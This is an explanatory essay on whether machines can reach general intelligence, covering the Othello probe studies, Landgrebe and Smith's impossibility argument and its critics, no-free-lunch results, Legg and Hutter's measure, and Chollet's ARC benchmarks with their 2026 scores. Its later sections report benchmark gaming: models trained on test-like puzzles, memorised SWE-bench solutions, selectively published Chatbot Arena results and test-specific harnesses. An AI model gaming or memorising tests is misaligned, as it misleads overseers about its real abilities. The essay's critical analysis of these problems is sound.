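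The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million random games. It saw only lists of moves, never a board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. On games with that opening, this copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

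The researchers then tested whether the transformer represented the board internally. They trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the transformer's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% when they used the activity of an untrained transformer.

A probe can find information that the transformer never uses, so the researchers also changed the internal activity until the probe indicated a different disc on one square. The transformer's predictions changed to match the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is the best evidence in the paper because it shows that the internal board affects the transformer's predictions.

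Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a much simpler probe works if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than by whether they are black or white. The transformer had in effect learned to sort the discs into "mine" and "yours", though it was not explicitly trained to do so.

The internal board may be messier than this suggests. A 2024 analysis on LessWrong found that the transformer seems to compute the board from many separate rules of thumb, each about a few squares. That year, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on New York taxi routes. It almost always gave valid directions, but the street map implied by its directions contained impossible streets, and it did much worse when detours forced it off its route.

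A network trained only to predict moves formed a usable record of a board it was never shown. Its training games were random, so it was not trained to win. Finding planning inside a trained agent requires other experiments.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

A board game has fixed rules, and most of life doesn't. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, use this difference to argue that a machine with human-level intelligence is impossible. They extend the claim even to machines as intelligent as crows, and they compare it to the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine. In slightly shortened form, the argument is:

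1. An artificial general intelligence would need to be at least about as intelligent as a human being.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, we need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No such model is possible for a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So an artificial general intelligence is impossible.

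Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" in a technical sense, listing seven features that the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) goes through in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. For example, a complex system gains and loses parts, draws energy from outside and so never settles down, and has a shifting boundary with its surroundings. It is also chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. The weather and the stock market are standard examples.

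Step 2 looks wrong as it stands. Nobody built AlphaZero or the Othello transformer by modelling a brain, though neither is generally intelligent. The 2026 paper gives an argument that applies more directly to learned systems. Training makes a network's average error small on a set of examples. That small error is a guide to its future errors only if future cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as it did in the examples. Landgrebe and Smith think that human behaviour and its surroundings never meet this condition, because their statistics keep shifting. If so, no amount of past data would be a guide to future cases.

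The taxi transformer shows that the problem is real. But the argument works only if learned systems always fail when the statistics shift, and it establishes only that they aren't guaranteed to succeed. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines won't cope with token sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false. Almost every long game in the Othello tests was new to the transformer, and one copy was trained without an entire family of openings.

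They also discount AI systems' rising benchmark scores, but grant that a flawed benchmark doesn't show that a machine lacks the ability.

### A gamble with two averages

Landgrebe and Smith attribute the problem to non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process, taken from the physicist Ole Peters, is a gamble in which each toss of a fair coin multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6.

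The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the players' average wealth grows by 5% a round. But someone who plays for a long time will win about as often as they lose. A win and a loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, so a typical player loses about 5% a round.

After two rounds, a player who starts with $100 is equally likely to have $225, $90, $90 or $36. The average is $110.25, but three out of four players have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,000 because a few very lucky players have nearly all the money. The typical player has about 52 cents, and only about 14% of players are ahead.

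So an average over many people can be a very poor guide to any one person's future. A program that learned only the 5% average would make the mistake of applying it to each player. But the gamble is easy to model, and the last two paragraphs contain a complete model of it. Although the gamble is non-ergodic, its rules and odds never change, so a program could learn the factors 1.5 and 0.6 from past rounds and correctly predict that most players will lose.

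Landgrebe and Smith admit that this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. Their argument therefore depends on the shifting statistics alone, but a process can be non-ergodic even if its statistics don't shift.

### The physical Church-Turing principle

If a brain is a physical system, and a computer can simulate any physical system, then a computer can in principle do what a brain does. The Church-Turing thesis is too weak to support this argument, but a stronger principle might. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every physical system that anyone could build or find with finite means. He had in mind a quantum computer, because ordinary Turing machines can't satisfy the principle in his strict sense.

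Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. The first is that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. The second is that a simulation has to start from equations and an initial state, and nobody could obtain these for a brain, which has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. The third is that even an exact simulation of one brain couldn't predict that brain's environment.

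They call themselves strict materialists. They say that we can't get a model of the brain's workings, but they don't say that those workings would be uncomputable if we knew them.

Their point about the initial state is a good reason not to expect anyone to copy a brain particle by particle. But defenders of the principle use it only to show that nothing in physics rules out a thinking computer, and a lack of measurements doesn't count against that. The point about prediction is weaker still. An exact simulation of a person would be no better or worse than that person at predicting the future. If it did everything the person would have done, it would be as generally intelligent as the person.

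The paper concludes that simulation may be possible in principle, but that no one can obtain the models in practice. This claim is much more modest than the comparison with perpetual motion suggests.

### Coping without a complete model

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) makes a similar complaint about the 2022 book. The book claims a mathematical impossibility but offers no proof like the one for the halting problem. It shows that no *known* kind of mathematics can model complex systems completely. To rule out new kinds, it cites physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought no such advance would ever come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and remarks that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either.

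Rapaport's more important objection is that intelligence may not need a complete model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. People don't drive that reliably, and Rapaport thinks the sensible question is whether the cars would have fewer serious accidents overall. He adds that models are often useful because they leave things out. A balloonist who knew the position of every gas atom in the balloon would have far more information than one who knew the gas's temperature and pressure, but would find the balloon harder to fly.

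Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, frames the same point as a dilemma. He reconstructs what he calls the coping argument roughly as follows. People cope with complex systems such as the weather and the economy. If their brains were computers, they could do this only by modelling those systems accurately enough to predict them reliably. No computer can do that, so their brains aren't computers.

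Simon asks what "cope" means here. If it means doing as well as someone who had such a model, people don't cope. They can't say whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so they pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. If it means getting by with rules of thumb like this one, people do cope, but a computer might too, because it can also follow rules of thumb. Landgrebe and Smith have replied that they never made the coping argument, and they agree with Simon that it is flawed.

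Their 2026 paper still comes close to it. They write that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. If a brain can do this without containing a mathematical model of its surroundings, doing it doesn't require such a model, and they would need some other reason to think that a machine requires one.

Simon also distinguishes two meanings of "emulating a brain", copying a particular person and building an intelligent system. Forecasters can't predict the exact minute a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, it may be impossible to build a copy of a particular person that would make all the same choices, which would matter to anyone who hoped to live on as software. An artificial general intelligence only has to be an intelligent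 system, not a copy of anybody.

He doubts that good approximations are as rare as Landgrebe and Smith think. The equations for three bodies attracting each other by gravity have no practical general exact solution, yet approximations were good enough for NASA to bring back samples from one asteroid and deliberately crash a spacecraft into another. He also thinks that if intelligence did require a system with the seven features, some programs might have them. For instance, a network's weights keep changing during training, and small differences can lead to quite different results.

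Landgrebe and Smith deny asking for a perfect model. They say that nobody can model any complex system well enough to reproduce its behavior, and give the example of a parrot that masters a new situation at the first attempt. This answers part of Rapaport's complaint, but they still have to say how good a model must be. Nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead, but that doesn't show that a rough model is too rough for conversation or for a parrot's behavior.

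Rapaport also warns that a machine might "rule the world", in the words of the book's title, even if it missed puns and handled emergencies badly, and so fell short of the standard that Landgrebe and Smith set.

### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have the kind of proof that Landgrebe and Smith lack. They accept that human-like AI is possible in principle, but argue that learning it from data would take an impossible amount of computation. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any machine learning method, including methods not yet invented.

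The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the formal problem before he criticises the proof. Ingenia can draw as many examples as needed from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given length, that satisfies

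Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in situation s. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, so if 10 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, it is 10%. The program has to beat this chance by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as the descriptions of situations (of length n) get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time. These requirements are so weak that it would be remarkable to prove nobody can meet them.

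The proof uses a different problem, which computer scientists already have good reason to consider intractable. Someone receives strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1, and has to work out whether some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. They know that one of these is true.

Suppose that Ingenia had a fast method of learning. We could give it the labelled strings in place of situations and behaviours, and test the resulting program on new strings. If the program did clearly better than chance, we would know that a good short program exists. If the method kept failing to produce one, we could conclude that none exists. Ingenia's method would therefore quickly solve an NP-hard problem, and a fast solution to that problem would give fast solutions to a huge family of others for which nobody has found any. Most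 computer scientists believe that no such solutions exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

Guerzhoy finds the mistake in the distribution D. When the paper introduces the problem, D describes how people behave. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The proof needs this broader definition because its labelled strings have nothing to do with people. A learning method might work well on human behaviour but fail on those strings, and the proof doesn't apply to such a method. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern that looks learnable, but researchers have known such results since the 1980s.

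He shows that the same reasoning would also imply that machines cannot feasibly learn tasks they have already learned. The mathematics stays the same if we replace "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs", so learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, should be intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. Even learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones should be intractable.

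Guerzhoy compares the mistake, which resembles Keller's, to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its type are hard in general, even though some have a special structure that makes them easy.

Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that human behaviour is varied enough to include the hard patterns, since people can follow almost any algorithm with pencil and paper, including those that encrypt messages. Guerzhoy doubts that this reply helps. If the data include the person's written steps, the pattern may become easy to learn. If the data leave out both the steps and the secret key, no learner could predict the encrypted message, but neither could a human observer, and nobody thinks that general intelligence requires this ability.

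Van Rooij and colleagues gave Ingenia ideal conditions that a real engineer lacks, but they also made the task harder in one respect by requiring a method that works even for distributions unrelated to human behaviour. The ideal conditions therefore don't support their argument that the real task must be at least as hard.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like behaviour is learnable. Image classifiers succeeded partly because their designers used a kind of network that detects the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs. Nobody has proved whether any design suits human behaviour equally well.

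## Whether generality is a number of tasks, from 1997

Van Rooij and colleagues asked for a learning method that would work even on problems unrelated to human behaviour. Nobody can find a method that does well on every possible problem, because of a result in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997). Wolpert and Macready studied search methods, which look for a good option by trying one after another. They proved that any two such methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems, provided neither retries an option.

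An example with three boxes shows why. Each box is empty or holds a prize, so there are eight possible arrangements. A player may open two boxes and wants to find at least one prize. Whatever the first box contains, each unopened box holds a prize in half of the remaining arrangements. Every method of choosing boxes therefore succeeds in 6 of the 8 arrangements, and picking at random does as well on average.

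This seems to imply that no system can be more generally intelligent than another. But the average counts every arrangement equally, and in the world some arrangements are more likely than others. Suppose the first two boxes always have the same contents, which leaves four arrangements. A player who opens boxes 1 and 3 succeeds in three of them, but one who opens boxes 1 and 2 succeeds in only two.

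Wolpert and Macready accepted that the problems people face are never spread evenly over all the possibilities, but added that a regularity helps only if the method suits it. For example, a player who knows that two of the boxes match, but not which two, has no reason to prefer box 3.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, applied the point to people. He notes that people are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. They also solve packing puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. If people are generally intelligent, "general" can't mean "good at every possible problem". Anyone who wants to measure generality has to decide which problems count and how much each one counts.

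### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, counted all computable problems but gave the simple ones more weight. Their definition, achieving goals in a wide range of environments, came up earlier. In the mathematical version, an agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. Its universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

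- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
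- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

In a made-up example, one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10. A specialist that collects all the reward in the 10-bit environment and none in the 3-bit one scores 1/1,024. An agent that collects half the reward in the 3-bit environment and none in the 10-bit one scores ½ × 1/8 = 1/16, 64 times as much.

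Legg and Hutter reach the same verdict on Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They rank it below a very crude learning program, because Deep Blue can only play chess. The learning program keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action after each observation, and takes the best action in the table 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It would be hopeless at chess, but it could pick up simple regularities in many environments.

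The crude program misses some easy patterns. One environment rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one, so the agent only has to alternate between "up" and "down". The program's table doesn't record the previous action, so it can't learn this. A version that remembers the last two steps can, and it scores higher overall. A version that also plans two steps ahead scores higher still. Each version is more general than the last, and all are short algorithms.

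Complicated tasks add almost nothing to the score under this formula, even when there are many of them. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, about two lines of text, has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Most jobs would take far more than two lines to describe exactly, so mastering all of them perfectly would hardly change the total. This fits the view that doing more tasks doesn't add up to general intelligence, but it also makes the measure a poor guide to whether a machine could do a person's job.

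The weights also depend on an arbitrary choice, because a program's length depends on which universal machine runs it. Legg and Hutter point out that switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small. But a difference of 20 bits can multiply a weight by about a million, and that could easily change which of two agents ranks higher.

The 2025 paper *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* raises a more basic objection. It welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter defend the principle by pointing out that intelligence tests rely on it. After 2, 4, 6, 8, people expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers and gives 58. Critics who reject weighting by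 simplicity need other weights. Equal weights can't be spread over infinitely many environments, and the no-free-lunch theorems show that they would reveal little anyway.

A theoretical agent that Hutter named AIXI has the highest possible score. Before each action, it considers every computable environment that fits what has happened so far, giving simpler ones more weight. It then works out all the possible futures and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can calculate K for every environment. The score is uncomputable for the same reason, so Legg and Veness approximated it to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

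AIXI does not imply that intelligence is beyond computers. No computer can reach the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, but there is no evidence that people can either, and the scores of computable agents can still differ widely.

### Buying skill with knowledge or data

Chollet thinks a single scale for all possible minds is a mistake, and that tests should use the range of tasks that matter to people. He also objects to measuring skill at all, because a developer can raise a system's skill without making it any more intelligent.

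A program can perform well at a task by relying on stored knowledge. For example, an engineer can write a chatbot that matches each expected question with a prepared answer. The chatbot may do very well on those questions, but Chollet holds that the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. He compares such a program to the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

The other way is with data. Imagine a program that stores millions of situations from a video game, each with a good response, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough examples it could play any video game well, yet it would be just as bad as before at anything unlike its examples. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were much like this. OpenAI's program Five had beaten top players of the video game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. Within days of its opening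 to the public, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how much the new situations differ from the old ones.

Suppose system A contains 1,000 procedures that programmers wrote for 1,000 tasks. System B contains none of them but can learn each task from three examples.

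| System | What it receives | Tasks it can do | What it needs for task 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 procedures | 1,000 | a programmer |
| B | 3,000 examples | 1,000 | three more examples |

A and B tie on any test of the first 1,000 tasks. Suppose the examples for task 1,001 turn "stone" into "nots", "lamp" into "mal" and "bread" into "aerb". B works out that it should drop the last letter and write the rest backwards, so it turns "cloud" into "uolc". A has no procedure for this and gives no answer. If someone added one, A would tie with B again, but only until task 1,002.

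The critics are right that more procedures would give A more skills without making it any better at acquiring them. But B runs on an algorithm too. In Chollet's formal definition, the learner is a program on a universal Turing machine, and it produces another program that performs the task. So the difference between A and B can't be that only A is "just executing algorithms".

B isn't good at everything. Its three examples also fit the rule "drop the last letter and write the rest backwards, except that 'cloud' becomes 'zebra'". B gets the right answer because it favours the kind of rule that people tend to set. On tasks with arbitrary rules it would do no better than chance, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. Chollet says the same of people, who learn quickly because of their built-in assumptions about objects, space and numbers.

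Chollet's definition also explains why critics so often change their minds about what counts as intelligence once a machine can do it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so people who play it well must have learned it, and they could have used the same ability to learn other things. A chess program may have no such ability. Chollet concludes that the only task that can prove a machine intelligent is learning many new tasks. This is a better defence than critics usually give for changing their standards, because developers can know in advance what would count.

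Learning quickly is only part of what people mean by intelligence, though. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who learns fast but knows little, is as intelligent as an adult. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Chollet wanted a definition that people could build a test on, and doesn't claim that his is the only true one.

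### What the ARC tests ask for

Chollet published his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, with the 2019 paper. Its tasks use grids of up to 30 × 30 coloured squares. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A typical rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The tasks require no language or schooling, and each has its own rule, so memorising old solutions shouldn't help.

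The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes all three versions:

- *ARC-AGI-1* is the 2019 test. A task takes people about 30 seconds on average.
- *ARC-AGI-2*, from March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules or makes one depend on another. A task takes people about five minutes.
- *ARC-AGI-3*, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions.

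A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a 64 × 64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nothing moves until the player acts. The player has to find out what the keys do, what counts as winning, and how to win. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation tells AI models only that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win.

The score depends on how few actions the AI system takes. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a fairly good human player needed by the number the system took, and squares the result. Later levels count for more. If the person needed 10 actions and the system takes 20, it gets (10/20)² = 25% for that level. At 50 actions it gets 4%, and the foundation stops it there. A system that tries everything until something works will therefore score close to zero, even if it wins.

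According to the paper, larger models and more training data barely improved scores on ARC-AGI-1 from 2019 to 2024. Scores rose only when models began to reason at length about each task before answering. This supports Chollet's claim that data alone doesn't produce the ability the test measures, but it also shows that a learned system can acquire that ability in another way.

On ARC-AGI-2, frontier models' scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. In between, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports 37.6% for the language model Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per task, and 54% for a system that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its solutions, at $30 per task.

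Some of this skill may come from training on similar puzzles. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, have trained models on large numbers of ARC-like tasks. Its evidence includes a run in which a Gemini model received a grid as plain numbers and wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC uses those colours, but nobody had told the model this or that it was taking an ARC test. A model can also generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the good ones, so a puzzle meant to be new may closely resemble those it has trained on.

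### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 was partly an attempt to stop this. The foundation keeps most of the games private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones. When it released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. The paper said that machines able to adapt very efficiently were "still well outside our reach".

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9%, at a cost of $19,000. The difference comes from the harness, the program that passes information between the model and the game. A language model handles one request at a time, so in a long game something has to determine what information from earlier moves it can still use.

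With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read. It also condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with OpenAI's reasoning effort setting at "none". That is 34 points higher than its score with the Standard harness at maximum effort, so how the system keeps its earlier work matters more here than how long it thinks.

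The higher score isn't simply a cheat, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and a test that makes a model forget its earlier reasoning may measure the wrong thing. OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its reasoning and condense its conversations.

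But a harness can also supply human intelligence. The foundation tested one that researchers had built around a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The foundation first responded by banning harnesses from its official scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's later position, which rules out harnesses made for the test but accepts general settings that every customer can use.

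That seems the right line, because a general memory that helps with any long task is part of what makes a system capable, and it doesn't matter much whether engineers put it inside the model or around it. The Standard harness is still better for comparing companies, because everyone gets the same one. News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW, which had made the same comparison, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

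ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down the rules of each unfamiliar game in its own compact notation. The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score about 48%.

ARC Prize didn't conclude that Astra was generally intelligent. The foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Most of the games take people a few minutes, and they involve no language, other people or physical skill, so a system could be excellent at them and still be slow to learn surgery or the violin.

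Chollet's 2019 definition takes account of everything a system knew or practised beforehand, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions in the game. A model trained on a large part of the internet may learn a new game in few moves because it has already seen so much. People also arrive with years of experience and whatever evolution gave them, and nobody knows how to compare that with a model's training on one scale. Astra's result is good evidence that it learns new games efficiently now, but not that it acquired this ability efficiently.

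Newer models have nearly exhausted the test. These scores from October and November 2026 are from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both harnesses, so the step from Astra's 62.7% to 100% can't be read as two months of progress. In the lower half of the table, Inkling 2 Small solves four out of five ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but gets almost nowhere in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Its skill may have come from training on similar puzzles, or exploring a game may take an ability that the puzzles never needed. Either way, its ARC-AGI-2 score would have been a bad guide to how it handled something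 new.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests like ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Inkling's scores support this for ARC-AGI-2. For ARC-AGI-3, the best check would be a new kind of test that no developer has seen, and the top models' first scores on it would be better evidence than their later ones.

### A claim that general intelligence is already here

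A commentary in *Nature* in early 2026 used the other definition of general intelligence, breadth of competence, and argued that large language models already meet it. Under this definition, a system must perform strongly in each of several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. The standard is the one people use when they accept each other as generally intelligent, which is well short of perfection. A machine therefore doesn't have to be good at everything, since no person is.

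Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, quotes and rejects the commentary. He accepts that language models do a great deal, but says they only behave *as if* they were intelligent. A model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law. A model may also console a lonely person, but it can't be present with anyone and has never felt a police baton in its back. Because engineers designed these models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person, he considers it circular to treat that text as evidence of thought.

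The charge of circularity is fair when people judge a machine by how convincing it sounds, but much weaker when something other than their impression decides whether it has succeeded. Salvaggio grants this for code, which either runs or doesn't, and says that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. The same is true of a game in ARC-AGI-3. Astra could finish a level only by meeting a condition it had to discover, so it didn't have to persuade anybody that it understood the rules.

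His other examples, like Searle's, concern experience. They are good reasons not to treat a chatbot as a friend or a witness. But someone could accept them all and still agree with the commentary, which is about what the models can do.

The commentary has the weakness that Chollet found in all measures of skill. Strong performance in many domains could come from a system like A with an enormous store, or from one like B. In people, breadth and efficient learning go together, so there was no need for the usual human standard to separate them. The commentary has a reasonable case if general intelligence means breadth, but if it means efficiency at learning, a list of domains isn't enough, and the evidence has to come from tasks that are new to the machine.

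### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Both definitions depend on test scores. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that these scores are unreliable for three main reasons.

The first is contamination, which happens when a model's training data contain the test questions or their answers. In one study they cite, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess its wording. Knowing the subject would help a model find the right answer, but usually not the exact wording of a wrong one. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects contamination in all its forms.

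The second problem is that companies can select which results to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it.

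The third is that the tests themselves can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified measures whether models can fix real software faults, and the best reported scores were near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on it. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

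Remembering solutions can inflate a model's score, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because the model often failed them, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the rest of the set. The audit is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show whether the models were better or worse than their scores suggested.

Landgrebe and Smith compare SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, which uses code that wasn't public. Leading models scored about 23% on Pro when it was released, while comparable models scored more than 70% on Verified. They admit that Pro's problems were also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the drop.

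They grant that a flawed test doesn't show that a machine lacks an ability, so they don't treat the audits as support for their claim that general intelligence is impossible for machines. They also acknowledge that models have some success on tests that resist contamination, though less than on the others.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines won't cope with what was missing from their training, and they expect tests with hidden and constantly renewed material to confirm this. ARC-AGI-3 is only partly such a test, because its private games are hidden and unlike the public ones, but the foundation doesn't constantly replace them. Astra scored 62.7% on the harness that gives every company the same conditions, which counts against the prediction. To defend it, Landgrebe and Smith would have to argue that the games were too similar to something in Astra's training, or that small games with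 fixed rules are too simple to test it. The second argument fits their theory better, and a test could check it by changing the rules mid-game.

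## Measuring whether machines pursue goals, from 2018

Test scores measure how well a machine does a task, not whether it pursues a goal. In 1943 Norbert Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed a way to tell, defining the kind of purpose that interested them most as behaviour controlled by feedback. A torpedo that homes in on a ship keeps comparing its course with the ship's position and correcting the difference. A clock goes through the same movements whatever happens around it, so it has no purpose in this sense.

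The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition fits too much. A marble in a bowl seems to fit it, for example. If the marble is pushed away from the bottom, it rolls back, and the slope pushes it back harder the further it goes. Nobody thinks the marble wants to be at the bottom. Wiener and his colleagues could say that the torpedo uses information about its target and the marble doesn't, but they would then have to define "using information" in a way that excludes the marble.

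### The intentional stance

In 1971 Daniel Dennett, who told the story of the robots and the bomb, used a chess computer to describe three ways of predicting behaviour. With the *physical stance*, we calculate what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of physics. With the *design stance*, we assume it works as its designers intended. With the *intentional stance*, we ascribe beliefs and desires to it and work out what a rational agent with them would do, without looking for a special mechanism that gives it a purpose. Someone playing a strong chess program can't follow its billions of operations, but can predict that it will move its queen out of danger by assuming that it "wants" to win and "knows" the queen is under attack.

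Dennett also answered objections like Taylor's by pointing out that we can predict nothing new about a lectern by saying it believes it is in the best place in the world and wants to stay there. Likewise, we can predict the marble's path better from simple physics than from any goal.

Philosophers disagree about what it shows when the intentional stance predicts a system's behavior well. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) read Dennett as an instrumentalist, for whom goals are a level of explanation that people use when a system is too complex to explain by its physics or design. On this reading, several goal-based explanations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own setting. Many philosophers of action instead think that a reason is a state inside the agent that causes its actions. On their view, a chess program wants to save its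 queen only if it contains the right kind of state, even if attributing that desire to it predicts its moves well.

Dennett thought that the intentional stance picks out real patterns. He imagined Martians who could use physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker ordering shares, down to how his fingers would dial the phone. If they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they would miss something true about him. Similarly, chess programs running on different chips all save their queens, but a list of the chips' voltages wouldn't show what the programs have in common.

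If a goal is a pattern of this kind, we ought to be able to measure how well it predicts behaviour.

### Agents, devices and swapped wires

In 2018, Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg showed how to calculate whether a system's behavior is better explained as that of a "device" or an "agent". A device just follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent has a goal and usually takes the action that serves it best, with an occasional random one. Their method gives simpler explanations more weight at the start, then uses Bayes's theorem to calculate the probability of each kind from the system's observed behavior.

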